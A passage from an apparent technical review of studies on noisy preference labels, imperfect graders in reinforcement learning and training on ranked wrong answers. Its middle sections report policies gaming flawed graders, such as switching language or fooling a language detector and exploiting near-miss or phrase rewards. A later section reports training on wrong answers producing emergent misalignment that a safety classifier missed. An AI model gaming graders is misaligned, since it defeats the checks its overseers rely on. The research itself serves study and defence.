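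The three types of error did about equal harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters and the type doesn't. But under all three types, the better answer is still more likely to win. Even with Gaussian errors and a gap of only 0.5, it wins 59% of the time. None of the errors favors long answers, confident answers or any other feature, so none could train the policy to follow a rule that contradicts the gold scores. Because all three types are unbiased, the experiment didn't test the effect of biased graders.

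Gao and colleagues also tested remedies. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model didn't help, and more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) made things worse. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some types of error. Based on the table, the type may matter because stochastic and Gaussian errors are concentrated in close pairs, where a threshold can remove them, while random errors are spread evenly.

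### Flips that depend on length

Later work tested a method designed for random flips on flips that follow a pattern. The method is Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed after randomly swapping 10% to 40% of the pairs in a sentiment task. The swaps slowed DPO and lowered its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ did not make up the loss. Dr. DPO doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy currently assigns to the label of pair $i$, the ordinary DPO loss on that pair is $-\log p_i$. Dr. DPO minimizes

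$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_i^{1/\beta'}\,\big]$$

which multiplies each pair's usual gradient by a weight proportional to $p_i^{1/\beta'}$. Suppose the policy gives one label a probability of 90% and another 20%. Ordinary DPO pushes eight times as hard on the label that the policy disagrees with. Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ pushes only 1.8 times as hard on it, and with $\beta' = 0.5$ less than half as hard. The policy's disagreement thus counts as a sign that the label is wrong. This is reasonable if errors are scattered and the policy has already learned the general pattern.

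In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on conversations with human preferences. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped labels by length so that shorter answers appeared better. They measured how often the trained policy ranked test pairs correctly. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels by length, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. A likely reason is that the policy learned early to favor shorter answers. Correct labels that favored a longer answer then looked like mistakes, and Dr. DPO reduced their weight.

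Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, did best throughout. For each batch of pairs, it finds the small change to the policy's parameters that would most reduce the average gap between chosen and rejected answers. It then gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks a lot under that change. This weakens the influence of wrong labels, though it doesn't identify them very well. With 20% random flips, only 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of the pairs were wrong, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

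A test with random flips alone could have missed the weakness of Dr. DPO. On Mistral-7B with 20% random flips, Dr. DPO scored 27.4% and GAPO 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, after a correction for answer length. (GAPO's lead was larger without the correction, at 29.9% to 23.3%.)

The length experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it comes from the developers of a competing method, but other evidence supports it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) in which errors tied to features of the behavior being judged significantly degraded a method built to resist noise. In some of those settings, a method without this protection often did better. Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of error hardly matters therefore seems to hold only for unbiased errors.

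### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Other experiments corrupt the grader's verdicts while the policy is training. Rad and colleagues did this to test their prediction that the sign of $J$, the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, determines whether a policy improves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two passes through the data and varied the errors in the test results. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

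Their claim that errors change only the speed of learning has weaker support, because real training has a limited budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 20.8 with a clean grader. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Longer training may not close this gap, because the theory predicts that a policy penalized for drifting from the reference model settles on a mixture of correct and wrong answers that depends on $J$.

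The theory also suggests why false positives do more harm here. When the policy gets most answers wrong, they slow learning more than false negatives do, because the speed of learning depends on $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose that 80% of answers are wrong. A strict grader rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, while a lenient grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 60% of wrong ones. Both have $J = 0.3$. The strict grader accepts 16% of all answers and the lenient one 66%, which gives standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.47, so learning starts about a quarter slower with the lenient grader. When 90% of answers are correct, the strict grader slows learning more.

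#### How the errors are grouped

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems from MBPP, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for all 16 answers with probability $p$, the flip rate. Without errors, the policy scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems, averaged over two late checkpoints. The loss was under 1 percentage point at the flip rates tested up to 20%, and about 2 points at 30%. The policy's best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The small losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at a flip rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

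The tolerance comes partly from how GRPO works. It compares the answers in a group with one another, so reversing the whole group reverses every comparison exactly. If $A$ is the push that an answer would get from correct rewards, the average push is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When whole groups are reversed with probability $p = 0.2$, the average training update keeps 60% of its normal size and still points in the right direction. Errors in single answers or single tests can instead scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing all results for single answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing single test results lowered it to 0.854. GLM4 9B, from another model family, showed a similar difference, but most of these settings had only one or two runs.

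Plesner and colleagues also varied false negatives and false positives separately. The table gives the policy's best score in each setting.

| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
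| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

According to the paper, this design can't show which kind of error does more harm. The errors again applied to whole groups. A false-negative event turned every passed test in the group into a failure, and a false-positive event turned every failure into a pass. If only one of the two events occurred, all answers got the same reward and the policy learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both occurred, passes and failures were swapped. Exchanging the two error rates leaves the chance of each outcome unchanged, so two settings that differ only in this way should get different results almost only by chance. In the table, such pairs differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives a sense of how much one run can vary.

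Some of the improvement in these experiments comes from a formatting penalty rather than from correct verdicts. The policy lost reward whenever it failed to produce a proper block of code, and Plesner and colleagues left this penalty intact. With whole-group flips at 50%, the test results carried no information on average, yet Qwen3 8B's best score still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. A policy that starts out making many formatting errors can therefore look more tolerant of wrong verdicts than it is.

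### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on the answer. They trained two models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly. Both models started with roughly 20% of answers correct. The table shows the percentage correct after 500 training steps.

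| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
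| Accepts any answer with a feature that suits sound work | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a feature that goes with unsound work | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did little harm to Qwen3 and somewhat more to OLMo3. Rejecting correct answers in a common format did almost no lasting harm, because the policy learned to use another format. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen3 switched to Chinese and OLMo3 learned to produce answers that the language detector misclassified.

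Systematic false positives did far more damage. With the near-miss grader, the policy learned to give nearly right answers, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting almost everything. GRPO then had no differences in reward to learn from, and progress stopped. Turning partial credit into a pass mark carries the same risk, because if the threshold accepts nearly right answers, the policy gets no reward for improving them.

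The last two rows of the table show an even larger difference between graders with the same kind of flaw. Early in training, an answer with the rewarded feature always earned 1, while an answer without it earned about 0.2 on average, so the policy could gain reward more quickly by producing the feature than by learning arithmetic. The effect on accuracy depended on the behavior that came with the feature. One feature fitted easily into a careful solution, so accuracy rose and then stalled. The other led the policy to adopt a style of answer that was usually wrong, and the policy lost nearly all its ability to do the task.

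Both graders accept every correct answer, so $J$ is 1 minus the false-positive rate and is never negative. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a policy collapses only if $J$ is negative. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but here the policy could choose the wrong answers that were certain to pass.

#### Predicting the outcome

Egashira and colleagues then trained 51 policies, each with a grader that rewarded a different short phrase. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. For each one, they calculated the conditional advantage:

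$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ is than the model's other answers to the same question, according to the perfect grader. A negative value means that answers with the phrase tend to be worse than average.

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Common phrases with a negative one led to collapse, while rarer ones tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13. The policy ended at about 89% accuracy with the phrase that appeared in 5.9% of initial answers, and at 2% with the one that appeared in 12.8%. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less harm than the more common phrase, even though that phrase initially let through only about an eighth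 of answers.

Other results also show that the grader's initial error rate predicts little about the final policy. When the near-miss grader accepted errors on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. The effect of grader errors also depends on the starting model. The feature that destroyed both models in the table had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never produced it. But accepting near misses made that model collapse at most thresholds, perhaps because it could already get close to the correct value.

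Policies exploit a flaw in the grader only if doing so earns reward reliably. When the grader rewarded the most harmful feature only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Using a perfect grader on one step in ten also helped, turning most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

### Why "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

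Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) came out a few months before Egashira and colleagues' paper and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang corrupted the answer key instead of the verdicts. Shao and colleagues (2025) had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and come within 5% of the result with a correct key. Zhu and Kang checked those answers and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct in another form or the original key listed only one of several solutions. The model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with a clean key. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

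The kind of error explains much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a verdict that was wrong on one pass was usually right on the next. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rejects the correct answer on every pass and rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make, so $J$ is negative on that question. Corrections designed for random errors don't address this, and Gupta and Joshi note that one such correction failed on Zhu and Kang's data even with the true error rates.

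At low error rates, the results differ less than the papers' titles suggest. With 10% errors, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, although on different tasks.

The effect of errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Some Qwen models improve on this benchmark even with random rewards, possibly because their training data included its problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much error a policy can tolerate.

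Training budgets and settings explain some of the remaining differences. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, found that random flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for drifting but without the usual limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring that limit raised the result of training with errors by about 6 points.

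### From planted errors to real ones

Natural graders make several kinds of error at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Egashira and colleagues combined the grader that rejected English with one that rewarded a harmless feature. Qwen3 learned the task after a delay, because answering in Chinese kept it from producing the feature. OLMo3 collapsed completely, although neither flaw alone had made it collapse.

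Plesner and colleagues also compared the added errors with those of a natural grader, replacing the software tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader but 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, far below the 0.880 it had reached with 30% whole-group flips. The smaller grader recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but it also accepted more failures. The policy's true score peaked early and then fell while the grader's rewards kept rising. Each grader was used in only one run, and the two differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which errors caused the damage.

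Researchers can also repair natural errors instead of planting artificial ones. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Across five models, policies trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. This design measures how much natural errors reduce accuracy, but it requires the careful labeling that silver labels are meant to avoid.

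Results from reinforcement learning also may not carry over to fixed preference pairs. In ordinary DPO, the pairs don't change, so the policy can't get more reward by producing a flawed feature more often. But a mislabeled pair stays wrong on every pass, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, which partly canceled out. Their whole-group flips have no close equivalent in a set of pairs with one label each. Of these experiments, Cho and colleagues' is the most relevant to silver preference labels, since it shows that a model can learn a false rule from a fixed set of pairs without any feedback from the policy.

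## Training on wrong answers ranked by a grader

Real silver labels contain whatever errors the grader makes. In the second half of their study, Yao and colleagues trained a model on such labels, using only wrong answers. A language model wrote ten answers to each question, the researchers removed the correct ones, and a grader ranked the rest in pairs. The training sets held about 300 questions on shortest paths and about 500 in each of the other three tasks. Hard questions supplied most of the pairs, since a question with ten wrong answers yields 45 pairs, while one with three yields only 3.

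The researchers drew 4,000 pairs and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights and keeps them fixed while training a small set of added weights.

Yao and colleagues trained eight models for each task, one for each combination of two answer sources and four kinds of label. The answers came either from Llama 3 8B alone or from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together. The labels came from GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts (after the order-swapping check), its grades with the M50 threshold, its grades with the M10 threshold, or the proxy score directly.

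### Results by task

The table compares the original model with the average of the eight trained models, in percent. The proxy score covers only the answers that are still wrong.

| Task | Accuracy | Proxy score of wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5 → 58.7 | 46.6 → 52.3 | 23.5 → 22.2 |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 8.0 | 53.2 → 66.7 | 57.6 → 52.1 |
| COM² | 66.9 → 68.3 | 31.2 → 33.7 | 5.3 → 5.2 |
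| Shortest paths | 14.2 → 22.5 | 75.0 → 82.9 | 64.9 → 54.2 |

Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, although the training pairs contained no correct answers. The best setting, which used GPT-4o's M10 grades on answers from all three models, raised it by 7.0 points. In that setting, accuracy rose by 16.1 points on shortest paths and 10.2 on biographies, but by only about 1 point on each multiple-choice task. Yao and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options.

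The calibration error measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Yao and colleagues took the probability the model assigned to an answer as its confidence, sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, and computed

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_k$ and $\mathrm{conf}_k$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The error fell by 4.4 points on average, mostly on shortest paths. On Knowledge Crosswords it rose in half of the settings.

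A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy rises, even if the model is no more cautious. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the original model's average confidence on shortest paths would be about 79% (14.2 accuracy + 64.9 error). Training with the M10 labels on mixed answers would raise it to about 83% (30.3 + 52.2), so the error fell only because accuracy rose. Training with the pairwise labels on the model's own answers would lower it to about 67%, making the model more cautious. This fits the paper's finding that pairwise labels gave the best calibration. Yao and colleagues suspect that a threshold harms calibration because it removes the close comparisons.

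### More accurate labels did not reliably help

The next table gives the average change over the four tasks, in percentage points.

| Answers | Labels | Accuracy | Proxy score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o, pairwise | +4.1 | +5.4 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o, M50 | +2.8 | +6.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o, M10 | +6.0 | +9.0 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Proxy score | +4.1 | +8.5 | −3.4 |
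| Three models | GPT-4o, pairwise | +3.7 | +7.4 | −4.8 |
| Three models | GPT-4o, M50 | +3.8 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
| Three models | GPT-4o, M10 | +7.0 | +8.4 | −2.3 |
| Three models | Proxy score | +4.9 | +8.2 | −7.9 |

The paper calls the proxy labels an "oracle" because they are correct by definition when the proxy is the standard. Yet training on them raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, the same as training on GPT-4o's labels. The contrast was sharpest for shortest paths, where GPT-4o's M10 labels on Llama's own answers agreed with the proxy only 65% of the time. Training on those labels raised accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 18.2% for the proxy labels.

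Yao and colleagues also calculated the correlation between label accuracy and improvement, which was 0.260 for the proxy score, 0.002 for accuracy and −0.013 for calibration. These figures are only limited evidence because they come from just 32 combinations of task, answers and labels. Even if all 32 were independent, a true correlation of up to about 0.35 in either direction could easily produce a result near zero. The calculation also pools tasks with very different room for improvement. GPT-4o ranked wrong answers well on Knowledge Crosswords, where the gains were small, and less well on shortest paths, where they were large. For biographies alone, the paper reports a clear positive relationship on all three measures.

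The study doesn't establish why accurate labels helped so little, so the following explanations are inferences.

The size of the gap between the two answers in a pair may matter more than the accuracy of the label. The M10 threshold keeps only pairs that GPT-4o considered very different. The paper describes no such threshold for the proxy labels, so those pairs could include two biographies scoring 0.80 and 0.81. A model learns almost nothing from such a pair, even if the label is accurate. Training on only the proxy-labeled pairs with the largest gaps would test this. A later paper, *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives the idea some support. An LLM judge rated the reasoning in pairs of mathematical solutions, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

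GPT-4o may also have rewarded sound reasoning, which the path-length proxy ignores. If so, some of the labels counted as errors under that proxy would be useful. Lee and colleagues found that the most consistently useful gap was in whether each step followed from the one before.

Another possibility is that DPO helped in ways that had little to do with the ranking, for example by teaching the model to finish its answers in the requested form. Yao and colleagues name the Llama 3 8B checkpoint that Meta released without instruction tuning. If they trained that version, it had plenty of such habits to learn. Training on the same pairs with random or reversed labels would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such run. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier, random labels made a summarization model slightly worse, so we can't assume that preference training helps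 regardless of the labels.

#### Where the probability goes

Training on a pair of answers with DPO can change the probability of answers outside the pair. According to *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), DPO tends to widen the gap between the two answers by making the rejected one less likely, while the probability of the chosen one rises little or even falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained models on single questions with one-word answers, and the probability of the chosen word fell by at least 21 percentage points in every run. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the lost probability tends to go to answers that were already likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

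The simple policy used earlier, with a separate logit for each answer, shows when this helps. If a small DPO step raises the chosen answer's logit by $\delta$ and lowers the rejected one's equally, the correct answer $y^*$, which isn't in the pair, changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^*) \approx \delta\,\big[\pi(y_l) - \pi(y_w)\big]$$

The correct answer gains probability only if the rejected answer $y_l$ was more likely than the chosen one $y_w$. If the correct answer starts at 20%, the chosen one at 10% and the rejected one at 40%, a step with $\delta = 0.5$ raises the correct answer to 22%. If the 40% answer is chosen and the 10% answer rejected instead, the correct answer falls to 16%. Whether the correct answer gains therefore depends on how likely the two wrong answers were, not on which is less wrong.

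This mechanism alone can't explain the results, because Yao and colleagues tested the model on new questions. The model had to learn something general to do better on those, such as a better method or more careful arithmetic. If answers that are less wrong share more of these habits with correct answers, learning to prefer them could also make correct answers more likely.

### Pairs that contain a correct answer

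Yao and colleagues also trained on right-over-wrong pairs and on half-and-half mixtures of these and wrong-over-wrong pairs. They left out biographies, which have no clear correct answer. The table shows the average accuracy gain on the other three tasks, in percentage points.

| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B's answers | Three models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Mixture, proxy labels | 9.3 | 13.2 |
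| Mixture, GPT-4o labels | 4.1 to 7.5 | 7.2 to 10.6 |
| Wrong over wrong, proxy labels | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Wrong over wrong, GPT-4o labels | 3.1 to 6.4 | 3.3 to 6.0 |

Correct answers, when available, were much more useful. Most of their advantage came from Knowledge Crosswords, where right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy to about 80%, compared with 63% for the best wrong-over-wrong setting. On shortest-path problems, right-over-wrong pairs did worse. With Llama's own answers, they reached only 15.3%, compared with 29.2% from M10 labels. Llama rarely solved these problems, so its correct answers may have come from a few easy questions.

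The paper recommends combining right-over-wrong and wrong-over-wrong pairs, but the case for this rests on calibration. Replacing half of the right-over-wrong pairs with wrong-over-wrong pairs labeled by GPT-4o always lowered the average accuracy gain. The best mixture reduced calibration error by 10.7 points, compared with 5.9 for right-over-wrong pairs alone. The 10.7-point figure is uncertain because there may be a copying error: the mixture's results on shortest paths match those of a wrong-over-wrong run in the main experiment on all three measures.

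Label quality seems to have mattered more in the mixtures, where proxy labels beat every kind of GPT-4o label. This makes it harder to conclude from the main experiment that the ranking is unimportant.

### Other tasks and training methods

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other tasks. They tested the COM² models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and the shortest-path models on maximum flow, which asks how much a network can carry between two points. With GPT-4o's labels, average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 72.2% on HellaSwag and rose from 6.9% to 8.7% on maximum flow. Wrong answers to the maximum-flow problems also got much closer to the right value with GPT-4o's labels, as their average proxy score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. With the two sets of proxy labels, it rose only to 0.15 and 0.20. The model may have learned something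 about networks from GPT-4o's rankings that path length alone doesn't convey.

Training brought no clear benefit on two further datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | MedMCQA (medical questions) | SciBench (college science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 10.5 |
| Own answers, M50 | 56.5 | 9.5 |
| Own answers, M10 | 55.0 | 6.8 |
| Three models' answers, M50 | 54.8 | 10.8 |
| Three models' answers, M10 | 55.3 | 9.5 |

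Both datasets have correct answers but no obvious way to measure how wrong an answer is, although Yao and colleagues describe them as domains "without clear right-wrong distinctions". Many real tasks also lack such a measure, so the method failed on the two datasets that most resemble its intended use in this respect.

The training method also mattered a great deal. On shortest paths, Yao and colleagues replaced DPO with four alternatives, each in six settings. SimPO, which has no reference model, collapsed in all six. IPO (identity preference optimization, unrelated to the paper *IPO* discussed earlier) collapsed in four. ORPO and SPPO made the model worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that these methods are sensitive to noise and would need tuning for this kind of data. Since they had tuned DPO, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is best, but it shows that training on ranked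 wrong answers can easily damage a model.

### How far the design supports the result

Yao and colleagues used gold answers both to remove correct answers and to choose training settings. For each main run, they searched 81 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and training length, with three options for each, and chose among them on a validation set with known answers. The test questions were separate, so this doesn't invalidate the test scores. But a developer without an answer key couldn't choose settings this way, and the paper doesn't show how an average combination would have performed. Yao and colleagues list sensitivity to these settings as a limitation.

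The test sets were also small, with about 62 questions per task and only 38 for shortest paths. With one answer to each of 38 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 7 points. Judging by the reported percentages, each question was answered several times. This reduces the error, but by less than the same number of independent answers would, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Every run used the same random seed, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The 16-point gain on shortest paths is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but gains of 1 or 2 points, and most differences between the kinds of label, could easily be due to chance.

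GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one being trained, supplied every label that didn't come from the proxy. It made few mistakes on Knowledge Crosswords, so a developer could have trained Llama on its answers instead. The results therefore show that a stronger model's rankings can help a weaker one, but not that a model can improve on problems that no available model can solve, the case that motivated the study.

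On the three tasks with an answer key, accuracy is a safer measure than the proxy score, which also supplied some of the training labels. For biographies, accuracy itself depends on FActScore.

Yao and colleagues also limit their claims to questions with indisputable answers. They warn that people may disagree about which of two wrong statements on a social question is worse. A judge might prefer a stereotype about some residents of a neighborhood to one about all of them, and training on that preference could reinforce the stereotype.

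### Later tests with newer models

In the closest later test, Lee and colleagues sampled Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and built sets of pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong for the preferred and rejected solutions. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks before training. Right-over-wrong pairs raised this to 73.0%, and wrong-over-wrong pairs raised it to 71.9%, the smallest gain of the four. Even wrong-over-right pairs, which prefer the incorrect solution, improved the score.

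This supports the idea that much of the benefit doesn't depend on correctness. Lee and colleagues don't describe ranking the two wrong solutions in a pair, so the choice between them may have been arbitrary. If so, the model improved slightly without learning which mistake was less serious. But the gains are small, and Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which alone could produce a small apparent improvement over a fixed starting model.

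Interest in wrong answers has also grown because reinforcement learning produces many groups of answers with no correct one, and GRPO can't learn from these groups if the reward is all-or-nothing. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that even with 16 answers per group, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% were still entirely wrong at the end.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, took groups where every answer was wrong and ranked the answers by how far each one got before its first error. An LLM judge located the error, and a formula turned the fraction of steps before it into a reward below that of a correct answer. For example, if the first error in a five-step solution comes at step four, the fraction is three-fifths. They then trained two models only on these groups, using a GRPO-style method on a fixed set of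 answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 58.6 → 61.9 | 64.2 → 69.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 → 15.2 | 17.1 → 20.4 |
| MATH-500 | 80.4 → 80.4 | 83.6 → 83.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8 → 42.4 | 45.9 → 46.4 |

The average gain was 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one, compared with 0.7 and 1.5 from training only on correct answers. This is better evidence that models can learn from ranked mistakes than the Nemotron result is, but the setting was more favorable because the judge saw a reference solution. Chen and colleagues also report that the method helps less when wrong answers are short, noisy or go wrong early, which is likely on the hardest problems.

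Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue against rewarding the least bad answer. If four wrong answers in a GRPO group earn −2, −2, −2 and −1, the last is 0.75 above average and becomes more likely. Their method instead compares each answer with the minimum reward for a correct answer whenever the group's average is lower. With a minimum of 0, all four wrong answers are discouraged, the worst ones most. They used the method to train Qwen3-8B to judge solutions. Models trained on code did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and models trained on mathematics did better on code. The study doesn't cover DPO, but it suggests a way to use rankings of wrong answers without making any of them more likely.

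### Side effects of training on wrong answers

A model can become more accurate and still get worse at noticing its mistakes. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) used DPO to train a model on grade-school mathematics, with correct answers as the chosen responses. When the model checked its work, it flagged 67.8% of its errors before training and about 45% afterward. Yao and colleagues measured confidence only through answer probabilities, so their calibration results don't rule out a similar decline.

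Wrong training answers may also affect behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They told Qwen3.6-27B to write wrong answers and then make them worse in three rounds of rewriting. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's wrongness from 1 to 10, and they sorted the answers into five levels. They then removed the instructions to answer wrongly and trained a copy of the model on each level, with correct answers as a control.

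They then asked the models unrelated questions that test for harmful or deceptive attitudes. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. Across all four subjects, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model represented the training answers as false. The researchers suggest that this results from a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true.

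In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on one false claim at a time. Misalignment was usually lower when the training text described a world in which the claim was true than when the text came from a model told to assert the claim. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the data for any claim, so ordinary content filters would have missed the problem.

All of this training was supervised, and the model learned to reproduce the wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they didn't test DPO, so the finding doesn't directly apply to preference pairs. Training on a wrong-over-wrong pair raises the chosen answer's probability only relative to that of a worse one, and both probabilities can fall. The answers also differ, because Yao and colleagues used models' failed attempts at correct answers, which a model is more likely to treat as true than errors it wrote on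 request. Both differences suggest a lower risk, but neither has been tested. The risk is probably higher for methods that combine preference training with supervised training on the chosen answers, because these methods directly train the model to reproduce those answers. A developer who trains on ranked wrong answers could check for the problem by asking the trained model the same kind of unrelated questions.

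## Training on labels from weaker models and majority votes

Yao and colleagues relied mostly on labels from a much stronger model, but developers can also label answers without a stronger model, or without any judge. One way is to assume that the larger of two models wrote the better answer. Another is to have a model answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct.

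### Model size as the label

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta. If so, a model could improve from pairs in which neither answer is better than its own. They first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1, far more than in the preferred responses, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. Supervised training on the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4, because the model imitated them.

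The same test on answer quality gave much smaller effects. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. This control, which Yao and colleagues lacked, suggests that the choice of preferred answer matters, although differences this small could partly be due to chance.

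The main experiment started from Tülu 3, a set of open models with published training data. Its developers built the preference data by collecting answers from 22 models and having GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. No judge scored the new answers. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset.

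| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
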